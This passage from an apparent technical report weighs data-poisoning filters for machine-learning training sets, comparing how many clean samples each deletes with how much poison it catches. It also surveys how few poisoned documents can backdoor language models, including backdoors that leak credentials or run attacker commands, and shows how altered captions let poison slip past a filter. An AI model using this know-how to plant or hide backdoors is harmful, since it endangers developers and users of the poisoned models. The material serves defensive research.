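In the last attention layer, the automatic cut was lower than the best one. It caught 24 more poisoned samples and deleted 37 more clean ones, or about 1.5 clean samples for each poisoned one. In the middle layer, catching the last 26 poisoned samples meant deleting nearly 4,500 clean ones, although an intermediate cut might have caught them while deleting fewer.

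These prices also depend on the poison rate. The number of clean samples lost per extra poisoned one is

(rise in clean false-positive rate ÷ rise in recall) × (clean samples ÷ poisoned samples).

For the last attention layer, this is (0.82 ÷ 4.8) × 9 ≈ 1.5. If only one sample in 1,000 were poisoned, the last factor would be 999 instead of 9, and the same move along the curve would remove about 170 clean samples for each poisoned one. So a cutoff that is sensible at a 10% poison rate can waste far too many clean samples at 0.1%.

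### Improving the score

The output layer keeps more clean samples and removes more poisoned ones than the other two parts of the model. No threshold in the last attention layer could match it, because removing every poisoned sample there would mean deleting more than 70 clean ones. A developer who wants to lose less clean data without missing more poison needs a score that better separates the two.

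A defence can start with the few samples most likely to be poisoned and use them to find the rest. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) selects these samples by training loss, the model's error on a training sample. Models tend to learn a backdoor quickly, so poisoned samples usually end up with a low loss. Some clean samples do too, and no fixed threshold separates the two groups exactly, but most of the samples with the very lowest loss are poisoned. The method uses them to train a strongly backdoored model, which then serves as a reference for finding the remaining poisoned samples.

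TraceGuard, the filter for captioned images, also revises its choice of which samples to remove after a first pass. Li and colleagues found that, against the MP-Nav attack, its initial selection contained 5.0% of the poisoned samples and 20.1% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking samples at random. The revised selection contained all the poisoned samples and 4.4% of the clean ones. Deleting more samples from the same ranking could not have achieved this, because it would still have removed every clean sample in the initial selection.

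The revision helped because a ranking records the order of the samples but not how far apart they are. TraceGuard goes back to the raw measurements and looks for a small group at the top followed by a sharp drop. In MP-Nav, the poisoned samples formed such a group. When Li and colleagues switched this step off, the attack succeeded 96.33% of the time, compared with 0.67% with it on.

The same revision raised recall from 13.5% to 100% on another attack, Concept-Guided Backdoor, and reduced clean deletions from 15.1% to zero. But on PoisonedEncoder only recall improved, from 51.2% to 100%, while the clean false-positive rate rose from 5.9% to 10.0%.

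Differences between filters can be just as large. Across Li and colleagues' 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the poisoned samples on average and deleted 5.4% of the clean ones, while VDC caught 46.9% and deleted 23.0%. Moving VDC's cutoff could not have improved both figures, because catching more poisoned samples would have meant deleting even more clean ones.

To test how much the choice of samples matters, Li and colleagues also replaced TraceGuard's selection with a simple average of its six measurements and deleted the same number of samples. In five attacks, the success rate was between 24% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% with the full method.

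### How much poison can stay?

Whether catching a few more poisoned samples justifies removing more clean data depends on what those samples would have done if the filter had missed them. The WebQA set with rare-word triggers is an example.

| Filter | Poison missed | Clean deleted | Attack success | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 0 | 84.55% | 39.37% |
| CUBE | 0 | about 620 | 0% | 38.73% |
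| GradSentry | 0 | about 271 | 0% | 39.67% |
| GraCeFul | 39 | 0 | 0% | 39.37% |

GradSentry caught 39 poisoned samples that GraCeFul missed but also deleted 271 clean ones, and the attack failed with either filter. Results were similar for the other three triggers. GraCeFul missed 35 to 37 poisoned samples, GradSentry deleted 246 to 295 clean ones, and attack success was zero with either filter. The differences in accuracy between the two filters are small enough to be noise in this test.

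Zhao and colleagues argue that GradSentry should err towards deleting too much because even a few remaining poisoned samples may preserve a backdoor. The concern is reasonable, but their WebQA results don't support it. Those results leave some doubt, because the exact-match scoring would have counted a garbled version of the malicious link as a failed attack.

ToxicTextCLIP reports the opposite outcome. TraceGuard caught over 90% of the poisoned samples, a slightly higher share than GraCeFul caught on WebQA, but the ones it missed were enough to keep the attack working.

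Suppose a backdoor attack fails whenever k or fewer poisoned samples remain. If the attacker planted m of them, the filter needs a recall of at least 1 − k/m to guarantee that the attack fails. A recall that is high enough against 100 poisoned samples may therefore be too low against 10,000 and leave a working backdoor.

This rule assumes that all poisoned samples are equally useful to the attacker, which is rarely exactly true. The samples a filter misses may be the least typical, and they could be more or less useful than average.

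### How few poisoned samples are enough?

The best-known evidence on k comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic and its partners. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally trained on more text.

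The gibberish backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the attack. If we take 100 poisoned documents as harmless, a filter must remove 60% of them when 250 are planted, 80% when 500 are planted and 99% when 10,000 are planted. An attacker who can easily add documents can therefore overwhelm a moderately good filter.

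Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. This suggests that deleting some clean samples won't make the poison that a filter misses much more effective, since the share of poison in the data matters little.

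If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed as the dataset grows, a filter with a given false-positive rate deletes more clean documents for each poisoned one it catches. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about as long, the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model would be about 155 million documents. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would delete about 1.5 million clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones, or more than 6,000 for each.

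The number 250 shouldn't be treated as a universal constant. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Later results vary widely:

- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a backdoor became reliable with 23 poisoned examples in a fine-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, and with 15 or fewer in one of 7 billion.
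- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned agents to leak credentials and found no reliable backdoor in any run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training text and then trained the models on clean data to run commands on a computer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attacker's command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger, but on only 10.5% with another.

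Hu and colleagues' main test used about 100 million tokens of poison, while Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens. So an attack that has to teach a complicated action and survive further training may need far more poison, especially with an unfavourable trigger. But the attack still sometimes worked on Hu and colleagues' largest model at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or only about 500,000 tokens.

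The fine-tuning results also don't fit a single threshold. GraCeFul left 39 poisoned samples in WebQA and the backdoor failed in a 7-billion-parameter model, but 15 were enough to backdoor a model of the same size when the behaviour, trigger and training settings were different. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants can't look up k, so they can't work out what recall would be safe.

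### The same protection at very different prices

The attack success rate after filtering is a poor indicator of how much data the filter deleted. Han and colleagues tested SAGE and EPIC on CIFAR-10 against gradient matching, a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials without a defence and in 5% with either filter.

| | SAGE | EPIC |
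|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 897 | 20,174 |
| Poisoned images caught (of 500) | 480 | 60 |
| Clean images deleted | 417 | 20,115 |
| Clean-sample retention | 99.2% | 59.4% |
| Attack success | 5% | 5% |
| Clean test accuracy | 89.9% | 87.9% |

EPIC deleted 41% of the clean images but only 12% of the poisoned ones, so the poison rate rose from 1.0% to about 1.5%, yet the attack still failed. EPIC may have deleted the few poisoned images that mattered most, or losing 40% of the training set may have disrupted the attack in some other way. Han and colleagues don't investigate the reason. A 5% rate is only one success in 20 trials, so the two filters could differ despite their equal figures.

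The filters' accuracies differ by 1.9 points, which is small for a difference of more than 19,000 images. Neither accuracy is easy to compare with the undefended model's 94.9%, because Deep k-NN deleted only 225 images in the same test and its model still scored just 90.1%. Removing 225 of 50,000 images is unlikely to lower accuracy by almost five points, so the defended training runs probably differed from the undefended one in some other way.

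SAGE also had a set of 22 verified images, which EPIC lacked, and its results depended heavily on how those images were chosen. In a further set of tests, SAGE deleted roughly 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean images covered all ten classes equally. When Han and colleagues drew them without regard to class, it deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, even where it caught less poison.

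FLARE, another filter in Han and colleagues' comparison, lowers accuracy far more. It uses unusual activity in all of a model's hidden layers to split the images into two groups, then flags the more stable group. Han and colleagues tested it against Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that selects which images to poison. All four are clean-label backdoor attacks, and each poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10.

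| Attack | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, SAGE | Attack success, FLARE | Accuracy, SAGE | Accuracy, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 92.8% | 53.6% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 7.0% | 94.9% | 55.1% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 10.2% | 94.7% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 94.0% | 49.4% |

FLARE reduced attack success to about 10% or less in every case, but the resulting models classified only about half of ordinary images correctly. Han and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the amount of training data FLARE discarded. Random guessing among ten classes would pick the attacker's class 10% of the time, so low attack success is weaker evidence that the defence worked when the model is this inaccurate.

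SAGE preserved accuracy but left attack success at 46.2% in the worst case, which few developers would accept. None of the filters compared achieved both low attack success and high accuracy against the three Wicked attacks. Against Narcissus, activation clustering cut attack success to 4.3% and kept accuracy at 90.2%, a much better result than that of FLARE, which lost more accuracy without giving more protection.

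These FLARE figures come from a paper that proposes a competing filter, and FLARE might do better in other settings. SAGE's figures depend on someone having already found two poisoned images.

### Keeping only the surest samples

At one end of the trade-off, a filter deletes nothing, so it keeps all the samples, including the poisoned ones. Near the other end is what researchers call sifting, where a developer discards most of the clean data to be confident that the little that remains is clean.

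Meta-Sift works this way, selecting 1,000 images. The purpose is usually to give another defence examples of clean data, and such defences can be extremely sensitive to contamination. Han and colleagues cite tests by Meta-Sift's creators in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean examples were poisoned. For one detector, a single poisoned image among 100 was enough to make it worse than random guessing. If a developer drew 100 images at random from a set with a 1% poison rate, the chance of getting no poisoned images would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

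For this job, the number of poisoned images in the selection matters, but leaving out 49,000 clean ones does no harm because the developer can still use them elsewhere.

A ranking that is good at finding surely clean samples may be poor at finding poisoned ones. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift as an ordinary filter on CIFAR-10, deleting 1,000 images removed between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisoned ones. Random deletion would have removed about 10, so the ranking did better than chance, but it missed too many poisoned images to stop most of the attacks.

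A small clean subset can also serve as the whole training set if it is varied enough. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) aims for a subset that covers enough of the information in the clean data, rather than keep every clean sample.

Hash checks are strict in another way, because almost any change to a file changes its hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. The curators of a web dataset can publish a hash for each image along with its link, and developers who download the image later can reject it if the hash no longer matches. This stops the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated.

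Hash checking has practically 100% recall on images swapped after the curators recorded the hashes, but zero recall on images that were already poisoned at that point, because their hashes match. It also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized, cropped or recompressed. If websites had done this to 10% of the clean images, retention would be 90%, and the developer would have no cutoff to adjust.

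A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more of those images. But clean-label attacks also rely on small changes, so this tolerance could let some poisoned images through.

### When the poison rate changes

A filter that catches all the poisoned samples at one poisoning rate may miss nearly all of them at another. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for several attacks while keeping the dataset size fixed.

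| Attack | Poison rate | Share of dataset deleted | Poison recall | Clean samples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | four rates below 5% | 10% | 0% | 10% or slightly more |
| BadCLIP++ | 20% | 20.07% | 100% | 0.1% |
| TokenSwap | 25% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| TokenSwap | 50% | 50% | 92.1% | 7.9% |

In some of these cases, TraceGuard worked better when more of the data was poisoned. At a 20% poisoning rate, the BadCLIP++ samples stood out so clearly that TraceGuard deleted them and almost nothing else, and attack success fell from 99.2% to 4.0%. A filter that removes a fixed 5% of the data left attack success at 97.6%, because it could remove at most a quarter of the poison.

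Against Concept-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard caught all of the poison at a 10% poisoning rate but only 3.38% of it at 20%, where the attack still succeeded 90.35% of the time. When Li and colleagues used TraceGuard's ranking to delete exactly 20% of the samples, attack success dropped to 0.01%, so the ranking was good but TraceGuard had removed too few samples.

Knowing the true poisoning rate doesn't always help. When TokenSwap poisoned 50% of the dataset, using the ranking to delete exactly half of the samples caught 50.8% of the poison, which is what random deletion would achieve. TraceGuard also deleted half but caught 92.1%, because it had revised which samples to delete. Attack success was 4.4% after TraceGuard and 20.3% after the deletion based on the true rate.

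Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry at poison rates from 1% to 90% and report 100% recall at every rate. Scoring each sample separately probably explains much of this stability. At poison rates above 50%, GradSentry's average F1 was 98.82%, while CUBE's and GraCeFul's fell to 50% or less. GraCeFul deletes the smaller group of samples, which is the clean group when most of the data is poisoned.

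Overall recall depends on the mixture of attacks as well as the total amount of poison. Li and colleagues put 600 poisoned samples from four attacks, 150 from each, into a set of 100,000. TraceGuard's overall recall was 70%, but it caught at least 90% of the poison from three attacks and only one of the 150 BadCLIP++ samples. In a second mixture with fewer BadCLIP++ samples, the filter caught none of them, yet overall recall rose to 85.5%, largely because the proportions had changed.

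### When the attacker knows the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can try to make poisoned samples score like clean ones. Ideally for the defender, this ruins the attack. Li and colleagues tested such evasion by altering the images or captions in three attacks. TraceGuard's recall fell to 1% on one altered version of BadCLIP++, but that version succeeded only 8.1% of the time even without a filter, compared with 87.4% before the change. Changing only the captions left both BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav almost fully effective, but TraceGuard still caught all the poisoned samples without deleting more clean ones.

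The text-guided backdoor was much harder to defend against. The next table shows averages over three training runs for the original attack and for one version with altered captions.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Poison recall | 100% | 12.7% |
| Clean samples deleted | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Attack success without a filter | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| Attack success after filtering | 1.6% | 16.5% |

TraceGuard caught far less poison here and deleted almost twice as many clean samples. The attack seems no weaker than the original, though its success without a filter varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 19 points). An attacker can therefore worsen both sides of the trade-off at once. The developer would see only that the filter had deleted 10% of the dataset, as it did for the original attack.

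GradSentry held up better in a test by its own creators, who diluted the features that its score depends on. They tried two strengths of dilution on each of the four question-answering datasets. Recall stayed at 100% in all eight cases, and attack success fell to zero. On WebQA, the filter deleted about 257 clean samples at one strength and 264 at the other, within the range for the ordinary attacks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack may be possible.

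## When is filtering worth it if nobody knows whether the data is poisoned?

Filtering is worth it when it prevents more harm, on average, than its clean deletions cause. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) similarly write in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that a company will only pay for a defence that costs less than the damage from an attack, weighted by the attack's likelihood. A developer with an untrusted dataset rarely knows that likelihood, but can work out how high it would have to be for filtering to be worth it.

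### The break-even chance of attack

The calculation uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that someone has poisoned the dataset.
- L is the harm if the attack succeeds.
- m is the chance that the attack still works after filtering.
- C₀ is the cost of the clean samples the filter deletes when there is no attack.
- C₁ is the cost of the clean samples it deletes when there is one.

The next table gives the cost of each outcome.

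| | No attack (chance 1 − p) | Attack (chance p) |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 0 | L |
| **Filter** | C₀ | C₁ + mL |

The expected cost is pL without the filter and (1 − p)C₀ + p(C₁ + mL) with it. Filtering pays when the second is smaller:

(1 − p)C₀ + p(C₁ + mL) < pL.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

C₀ < p × (C₀ + (1 − m)L − C₁),

and so

p > C₀ / (C₀ + (1 − m)L − C₁).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of attack. If C₁ is larger than (1 − m)L, the filter does more harm than good even during an attack, so it is never worth using. The formula assumes that an attack always succeeds without a filter. It also leaves out the compute needed to run the filter, which is small for a dataset like WebQA, where GradSentry took Zhao and colleagues less than two minutes.

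### An example with two filters

Suppose that each 1% of the clean data lost does one unit of harm and a successful attack does 1,000. A successful attack is then ten times as bad as losing all the clean data. GradSentry and GraCeFul both reduced attack success to zero on WebQA, so m = 0. Their deletions from the unpoisoned set give C₀, and those under the rare-word attack give C₁.

| | GradSentry | GraCeFul |
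|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 10.64 | 47.54 |
| C₁ | 8.85 | 0 |
| Calculation | 10.64 / (10.64 + 1,000 − 8.85) | 47.54 / (47.54 + 1,000 − 0) |
| Break-even chance of attack | 1.1% | 4.5% |

If the chance of attack is 2%, the expected harm is 20 units with no filter, 10.6 with GradSentry and 46.6 with GraCeFul. GradSentry is therefore the developer's best option, and using no filter is better than using GraCeFul.

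GraCeFul is better than GradSentry only when an attack is very likely. If p is the probability of an attack, GraCeFul's expected loss is 47.54(1 − p) and GradSentry's is 10.64(1 − p) + 8.85p. GraCeFul's is lower when p is above 36.90/45.75, or about 81%. A developer that sure of an attack would probably reject the whole dataset.

Even the 81% depends on GraCeFul stopping the attack completely. It missed 39 poisoned samples, and if these gave the attack a 1% chance of working, they would add 10 units to GraCeFul's expected loss under attack. That is more than the 8.85 units GradSentry loses in clean data, so GraCeFul would never be the better choice.

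The units are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on L:

| Harm from a successful attack (L) | GradSentry's break-even | GraCeFul's break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.47% |
| 100,000 | 0.011% | 0.048% |

When L is large, the break-even is close to C₀/((1 − m)L), and C₁ hardly matters. Leaving C₁ out of GradSentry's calculation at L = 1,000 changes the result by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Retention on a clean-only set is therefore the most important figure for this decision. Someone who saw only GraCeFul's results under attack might assume that C₀ is zero too, and conclude that the filter is worth using however unlikely an attack is.

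The value of m is also uncertain. GradSentry stopped the attack in all 16 of Zhao and colleagues' main tests, but that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 17% even if those attacks were a random sample of what real attackers do, which they aren't. This uncertainty matters less than the uncertainty about L and p, which a developer could easily misjudge by a factor of ten. Raising m from zero to 17% moves GradSentry's break-even from 1.1% to 1.3%, and raising it to 50% moves the break-even to 2.1%.

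The assumption that each 1% of data lost does the same harm is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues' results for the NQ dataset suggest that a model may lose a tenth of its clean data without noticeable harm. If losing the first 10% did no harm, GradSentry's break-even would fall to about 0.06%, while GraCeFul's would still be 3.6%. If the filter mostly deletes rare and useful samples, each 1% lost could do much more than one unit of harm.

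### When the attacker also weighs costs

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) did a similar calculation in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* for attacks on trained models, in which an attacker slightly alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In one CIFAR-10 example, the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, so it improved overall accuracy only if the attacker altered more than about 17% of the images.

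That break-even point is much higher than those for WebQA, partly because Samsinger and colleagues give every wrong answer the same weight, whether or not an attacker caused it. In the WebQA example, a successful attack does far more harm than the deletions.

They also assume that the attacker attacks only when there is something to gain, so p, the chance that the data is poisoned, can depend on what the developer does. An attacker who expects a working filter has no reason to attack, but a developer who expects no attack has no reason to filter. Suppose a single attacker and a single developer know each other's possible gains and losses and choose at the same time, and the attacker gains only if the data is unfiltered. Then neither can settle on one choice. In equilibrium, p equals the break-even chance (1.1% for GradSentry at L = 1,000), at which the developer does equally well with or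 without filtering.

This is a reason not to drop a filter just because attacks have been rare, since the filter may be keeping them rare. It isn't a forecast, because real attackers and developers don't know each other's costs.

### Why most deletions are mistakes when poison is rare

Suppose a filter removes every poisoned sample and only 1% of the clean ones. The poison rate then determines whether most of the samples it removes are poisoned.

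| Poison rate | Share of deletions that are poisoned | Clean false-positive rate at which half would be |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 11% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |

Filtering faces a base-rate problem. When clean samples vastly outnumber poisoned ones, even a small percentage of the clean samples can be more than all the poisoned ones. For half of the removed samples to be poisoned, the false-positive rate on clean samples has to be about as low as the poison rate.

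Security researchers have known about the problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one ordinary record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 100% of intrusions instead of 70% raises the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%.

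Axelsson worried that the person responding to the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. A filter that deletes samples automatically doesn't have this problem. In a dataset of 100,000 samples, ten of them poisoned, a filter with a 1% clean false-positive rate would delete about 1,000 clean samples to catch those ten. 99% of its deletions would be mistakes, but it would delete only 1% of the data. If it deletes the same share when nothing is poisoned and always stops the attack, its break-even at L = 1,000 is 0.1%.

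Low precision therefore isn't enough reason to reject a filter. It does matter if someone has to review every flagged sample.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tests for an attack before deciding whether to filter. Suppose a test detects every poisoned dataset but also flags a quarter of the clean ones. If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, only about 4% of the flagged datasets will be poisoned.

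### Using several filters

Most filters check for only one kind of anomaly, so a developer may want to use several and delete every sample that any of them flags. This can delete many clean samples. If five filters each keep 95% of the clean samples and their mistakes are independent, together they keep 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Ten such filters would keep about 60%.

If the five filters flag clean samples independently, they keep about 77% of them, which is close to the worst case of 75%, where no two filters flag the same clean sample. If all five flagged exactly the same clean samples, they would keep 95%. Filters that rely on similar signals should fall between 77% and 95%, but they're also more likely to miss the same attacks.

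Stacking filters can still be worthwhile. Suppose there are five equally likely kinds of attack and each filter stops only one of them. With L = 1,000 and the same clean losses with or without an attack, a single filter has m = 80% and is worth using when the chance of attack is above 5/200, or 2.5%. All five together have m = 0 and are worth using when it is above 22.6/1,000, or about 2.3%. So if one of these filters is worth using, all five are, provided that losing each 1% of data does the same harm.

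A milder rule is to delete a sample only if at least two filters flag it. If the filters' mistakes were independent, this would keep 97.7% of the clean samples instead of 77%. If each filter independently caught half of the poison, recall would drop from 97% to 81%. But if each filter detects a different kind of attack, a second filter will flag a poisoned sample only by accident, and the rule will miss nearly all of the poison.

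### How likely is an attack?

The highest estimate comes from a survey of 3,001 security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, published in September 2025. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26% said their organisation had been a victim of data poisoning. The sponsor, ISMS.online, sells a compliance platform and so has an interest in alarming results. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that poisoning had until then seemed more theoretical than widespread.

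Even if the 26% is right, it can't be used as p, because it counts organisations rather than datasets. If each organisation had trained models on 20 datasets, and each dataset had the same independent chance of being poisoned, that chance would be about 1.5%. That is above GradSentry's break-even at L = 1,000 but below GraCeFul's. With 50 datasets each, the chance would be 0.6%, below both break-evens.

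An older survey gives good reason to doubt the 26% figure. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 said yes. When asked what had happened, only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning, and only two of those five (1.4% of the whole sample) described poisoning. Another ten described data breaches or other security problems unrelated to machine learning, and nine gave answers too vague to classify. If respondents to the 2025 survey were equally loose about what counts as poisoning, the true figure could be far below 26%.

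In one of the two poisoning cases, employees of a partner company sabotaged the training data they were labelling. They feared that automation would take their jobs. Another respondent described a problem that only looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter had left one family of malware over-represented, which made a new model worse than the previous one.

These surveys could also miss attacks, since the victims of a successful backdoor may not know about it. The 2022 survey had a small sample and predates the boom in fine-tuning language models on public data.

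Other surveys don't measure data poisoning specifically. Gartner (2025) found that 29% of 302 security leaders had seen an attack on their generative-AI infrastructure in the previous 12 months, and 32% had seen an attack through an application's prompts. Attacks through prompts aren't data poisoning, and infrastructure attacks cover much more than training data. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy PwC, in which 3,934 business and technology leaders felt less ready for attacks on AI systems than for any other cyber threat. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, 86% felt prepared for data poisoning. How prepared people feel isn't evidence of how often poisoning happens.

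Documented incidents don't give a rate either. The cases in NIST's taxonomy, such as Tay and the attacks on Gmail's spam filter, prove that poisoning happens outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how many datasets were never poisoned. Recent warnings often rely on experiments. For example, Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cites as grounds for concern the study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

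The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in that study, warns in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that poisoning may be easier than people had believed, and that almost anyone can put poisoned content online. This is a good reason to raise one's estimate of p for text collected from the public web, but it doesn't show how many people are trying to poison it.

The source of the data probably matters more than any industry-wide average. In the 2022 survey, respondents who called poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't access the training data. One respondent's company used data from its own clinical studies. Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey of 271 practitioners found that research on poisoning tends to assume attackers can alter a larger share of the training data than companies allow. But they point out that some attacks need very little access, and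 the labellers' sabotage shows that keeping outsiders away isn't always enough.

A developer can decide whether to filter without knowing p exactly. With GradSentry at L = 1,000, filtering is worth it if more than about one in 90 datasets from the same kind of source is poisoned. That seems quite possible for a few thousand question-and-answer pairs from an anonymous account, but unlikely for a company's own clinical records.

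### When heavy deletion makes sense

A filter might stop every attack but delete 40% of the clean data whether or not there is an attack. If losing 1% of the clean data counts as a loss of one unit, and a successful attack as a loss of 100,000 units, this filter is worth using when the chance of attack is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. A developer with far more data than the model needs might value each 1% at only a tenth of a unit, which would lower the break-even chance to one in 25,000. So even though nearly every deleted sample is clean, heavy deletion is rational for someone who has plenty of data and can't tolerate a single successful attack, such as a company training a model that will control industrial equipment.

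Han and colleagues want a defence to meet three requirements: the attack should fail, accuracy should stay close to that of a model trained on the original clean data, and the filter should discard few samples. A developer with surplus data can relax the third requirement but not the second. In their tests, FLARE suppressed the attacks, but the resulting models got about half of ordinary images wrong. If a model is too inaccurate to use, C₁ includes the loss of the whole product, and only an enormous L would justify filtering.

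For a small, hard-to-replace dataset, the same 40% loss could be ruinous. If losing all the clean data would be as bad as a successful attack (L = 100), the filter is worth using only when the chance of attack, p, is above 40%. Such datasets often come from a hospital's or laboratory's own work, where p may also be low. The deletions can also cause catastrophic harm, for example if a filter removes the only scans of a rare disease from a diagnostic model's training data.

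Both kinds of developer would benefit from a lower C₀. If a filter deletes nothing when there is no attack, its break-even probability is zero. It is then worth using even when an attack is very unlikely, as long as it prevents more harm than it causes when one occurs.

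## How can a defence be built to remove nothing when nothing is wrong?

A filter can leave a clean dataset intact only if it can detect that nothing is poisoned. The simplest approach is to test the whole dataset first and filter only if the test finds poison. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* recommends this as future work because its own filter always rejects some clean images. SCR already checks for a class that stands out before it deletes anything, so it kept every image in three clean datasets.

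### Testing before filtering

Activation clustering splits every class into two groups, so it would damage every clean class if it always deleted the smaller group. Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018, proposed three ways to check whether a split comes from an attack:

- **Size.** A clean class tends to split into groups of similar size, while poison usually forms a distinctly smaller group.
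- **Separation.** A clean class usually forms a single cloud of points, so cutting it in two gives a low silhouette score.
- **Reclassification.** The developer retrains the model without one of the groups and then uses it to classify that group. If most of the images get their own label back, the group is probably clean. If most get the label of another class, an attacker probably took them from that class and relabelled them.

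An attacker who poisons half of a class will pass the size check. Clean data also sometimes forms well-separated groups, as CUBE's results on WebQA suggested. Reclassification is more informative but needs an extra training run for each group. It also fails to detect clean-label poison, because those images do belong to the class on their label.

All three checks need the poison to end up in a group of its own. In the CIFAR-10 tests from the same paper on training set cleansing, activation clustering cut attack success from 98.4% to 3.2% when the trigger was a small patch. When the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image, attack success stayed at 100%, even though the researchers had specified which class the filter should examine. The model had placed the poisoned images close to clean ones, so the two groups didn't separate poisoned images from clean ones.

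DIVA gives a single verdict on the whole dataset. *Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that poison makes a model more accurate on its own training data than on clean data. DIVA trains a classifier on the suspect dataset and measures its accuracy there, usually on a part held out from training. It then estimates the classifier's accuracy on clean data from measures of how hard the dataset is to classify, such as how much the classes overlap. The estimate comes from a regression model that the developer fitted beforehand to many other datasets, some clean, some poisoned and some with random labelling errors.

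DIVA flags the dataset if the measured accuracy exceeds the estimate by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and a measured accuracy of 90%, the permitted gap is 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 points, so DIVA would flag the dataset if the estimate were below 85.5%.

Chang and colleagues present DIVA as suitable for any attack because, they argue, every attacker wants to lower the model's performance. They tested it only on flipped labels in two-class tasks, where attackers do have that goal. A backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged, so there would be hardly any gap for DIVA to detect. A developer who filtered only when DIVA flagged an attack could therefore leave the entire backdoor in place.

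### What a gate costs

The best figures on the downside of a preliminary test come from model repair. The method in *LoRA as Oracle* looks for a backdoor in a trained model and then tries to erase it. For each class, it trains a small add-on that pushes the model towards that class, then measures the size of the change and how well it aligns with the existing weights. The attacker's target class should need only a small, well-aligned change. The method runs this test twice, once with real clean images and once with images generated from the model itself, and repairs the model only if the two lists of suspected classes overlap.

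This gate raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models. Ten were among the 24 models with ten classes and two among the 24 with more, probably because two short lists are less likely to overlap by chance when there are more classes to choose from. A false alarm lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average. The largest loss was 4.7 points, because the procedure rejects any repair that lowers accuracy by more than five. Averaged over all 48 models, the loss was about 0.7 points. Two other repair methods, applied to clean models without a gate, lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average.

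But if a gate misses an attack, all of the poison gets through. On CIFAR-10 models with 20% of the training data poisoned, the classes the method chose for repair included the attacker's target 96% of the time. With 1% poisoned, they included it 42% of the time. At that lower rate, the method chose about three of the ten classes, so picking them at random would have found the target about 31% of the time.

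The WebQA example shows when a gate is worthwhile. In that example, losing 1% of the clean data did one unit of harm and a successful attack did 1,000. Suppose a test raises a false alarm on 25% of clean datasets and detects 90% of attacks.

| Chance of attack | No filter | GraCeFul always | GraCeFul after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
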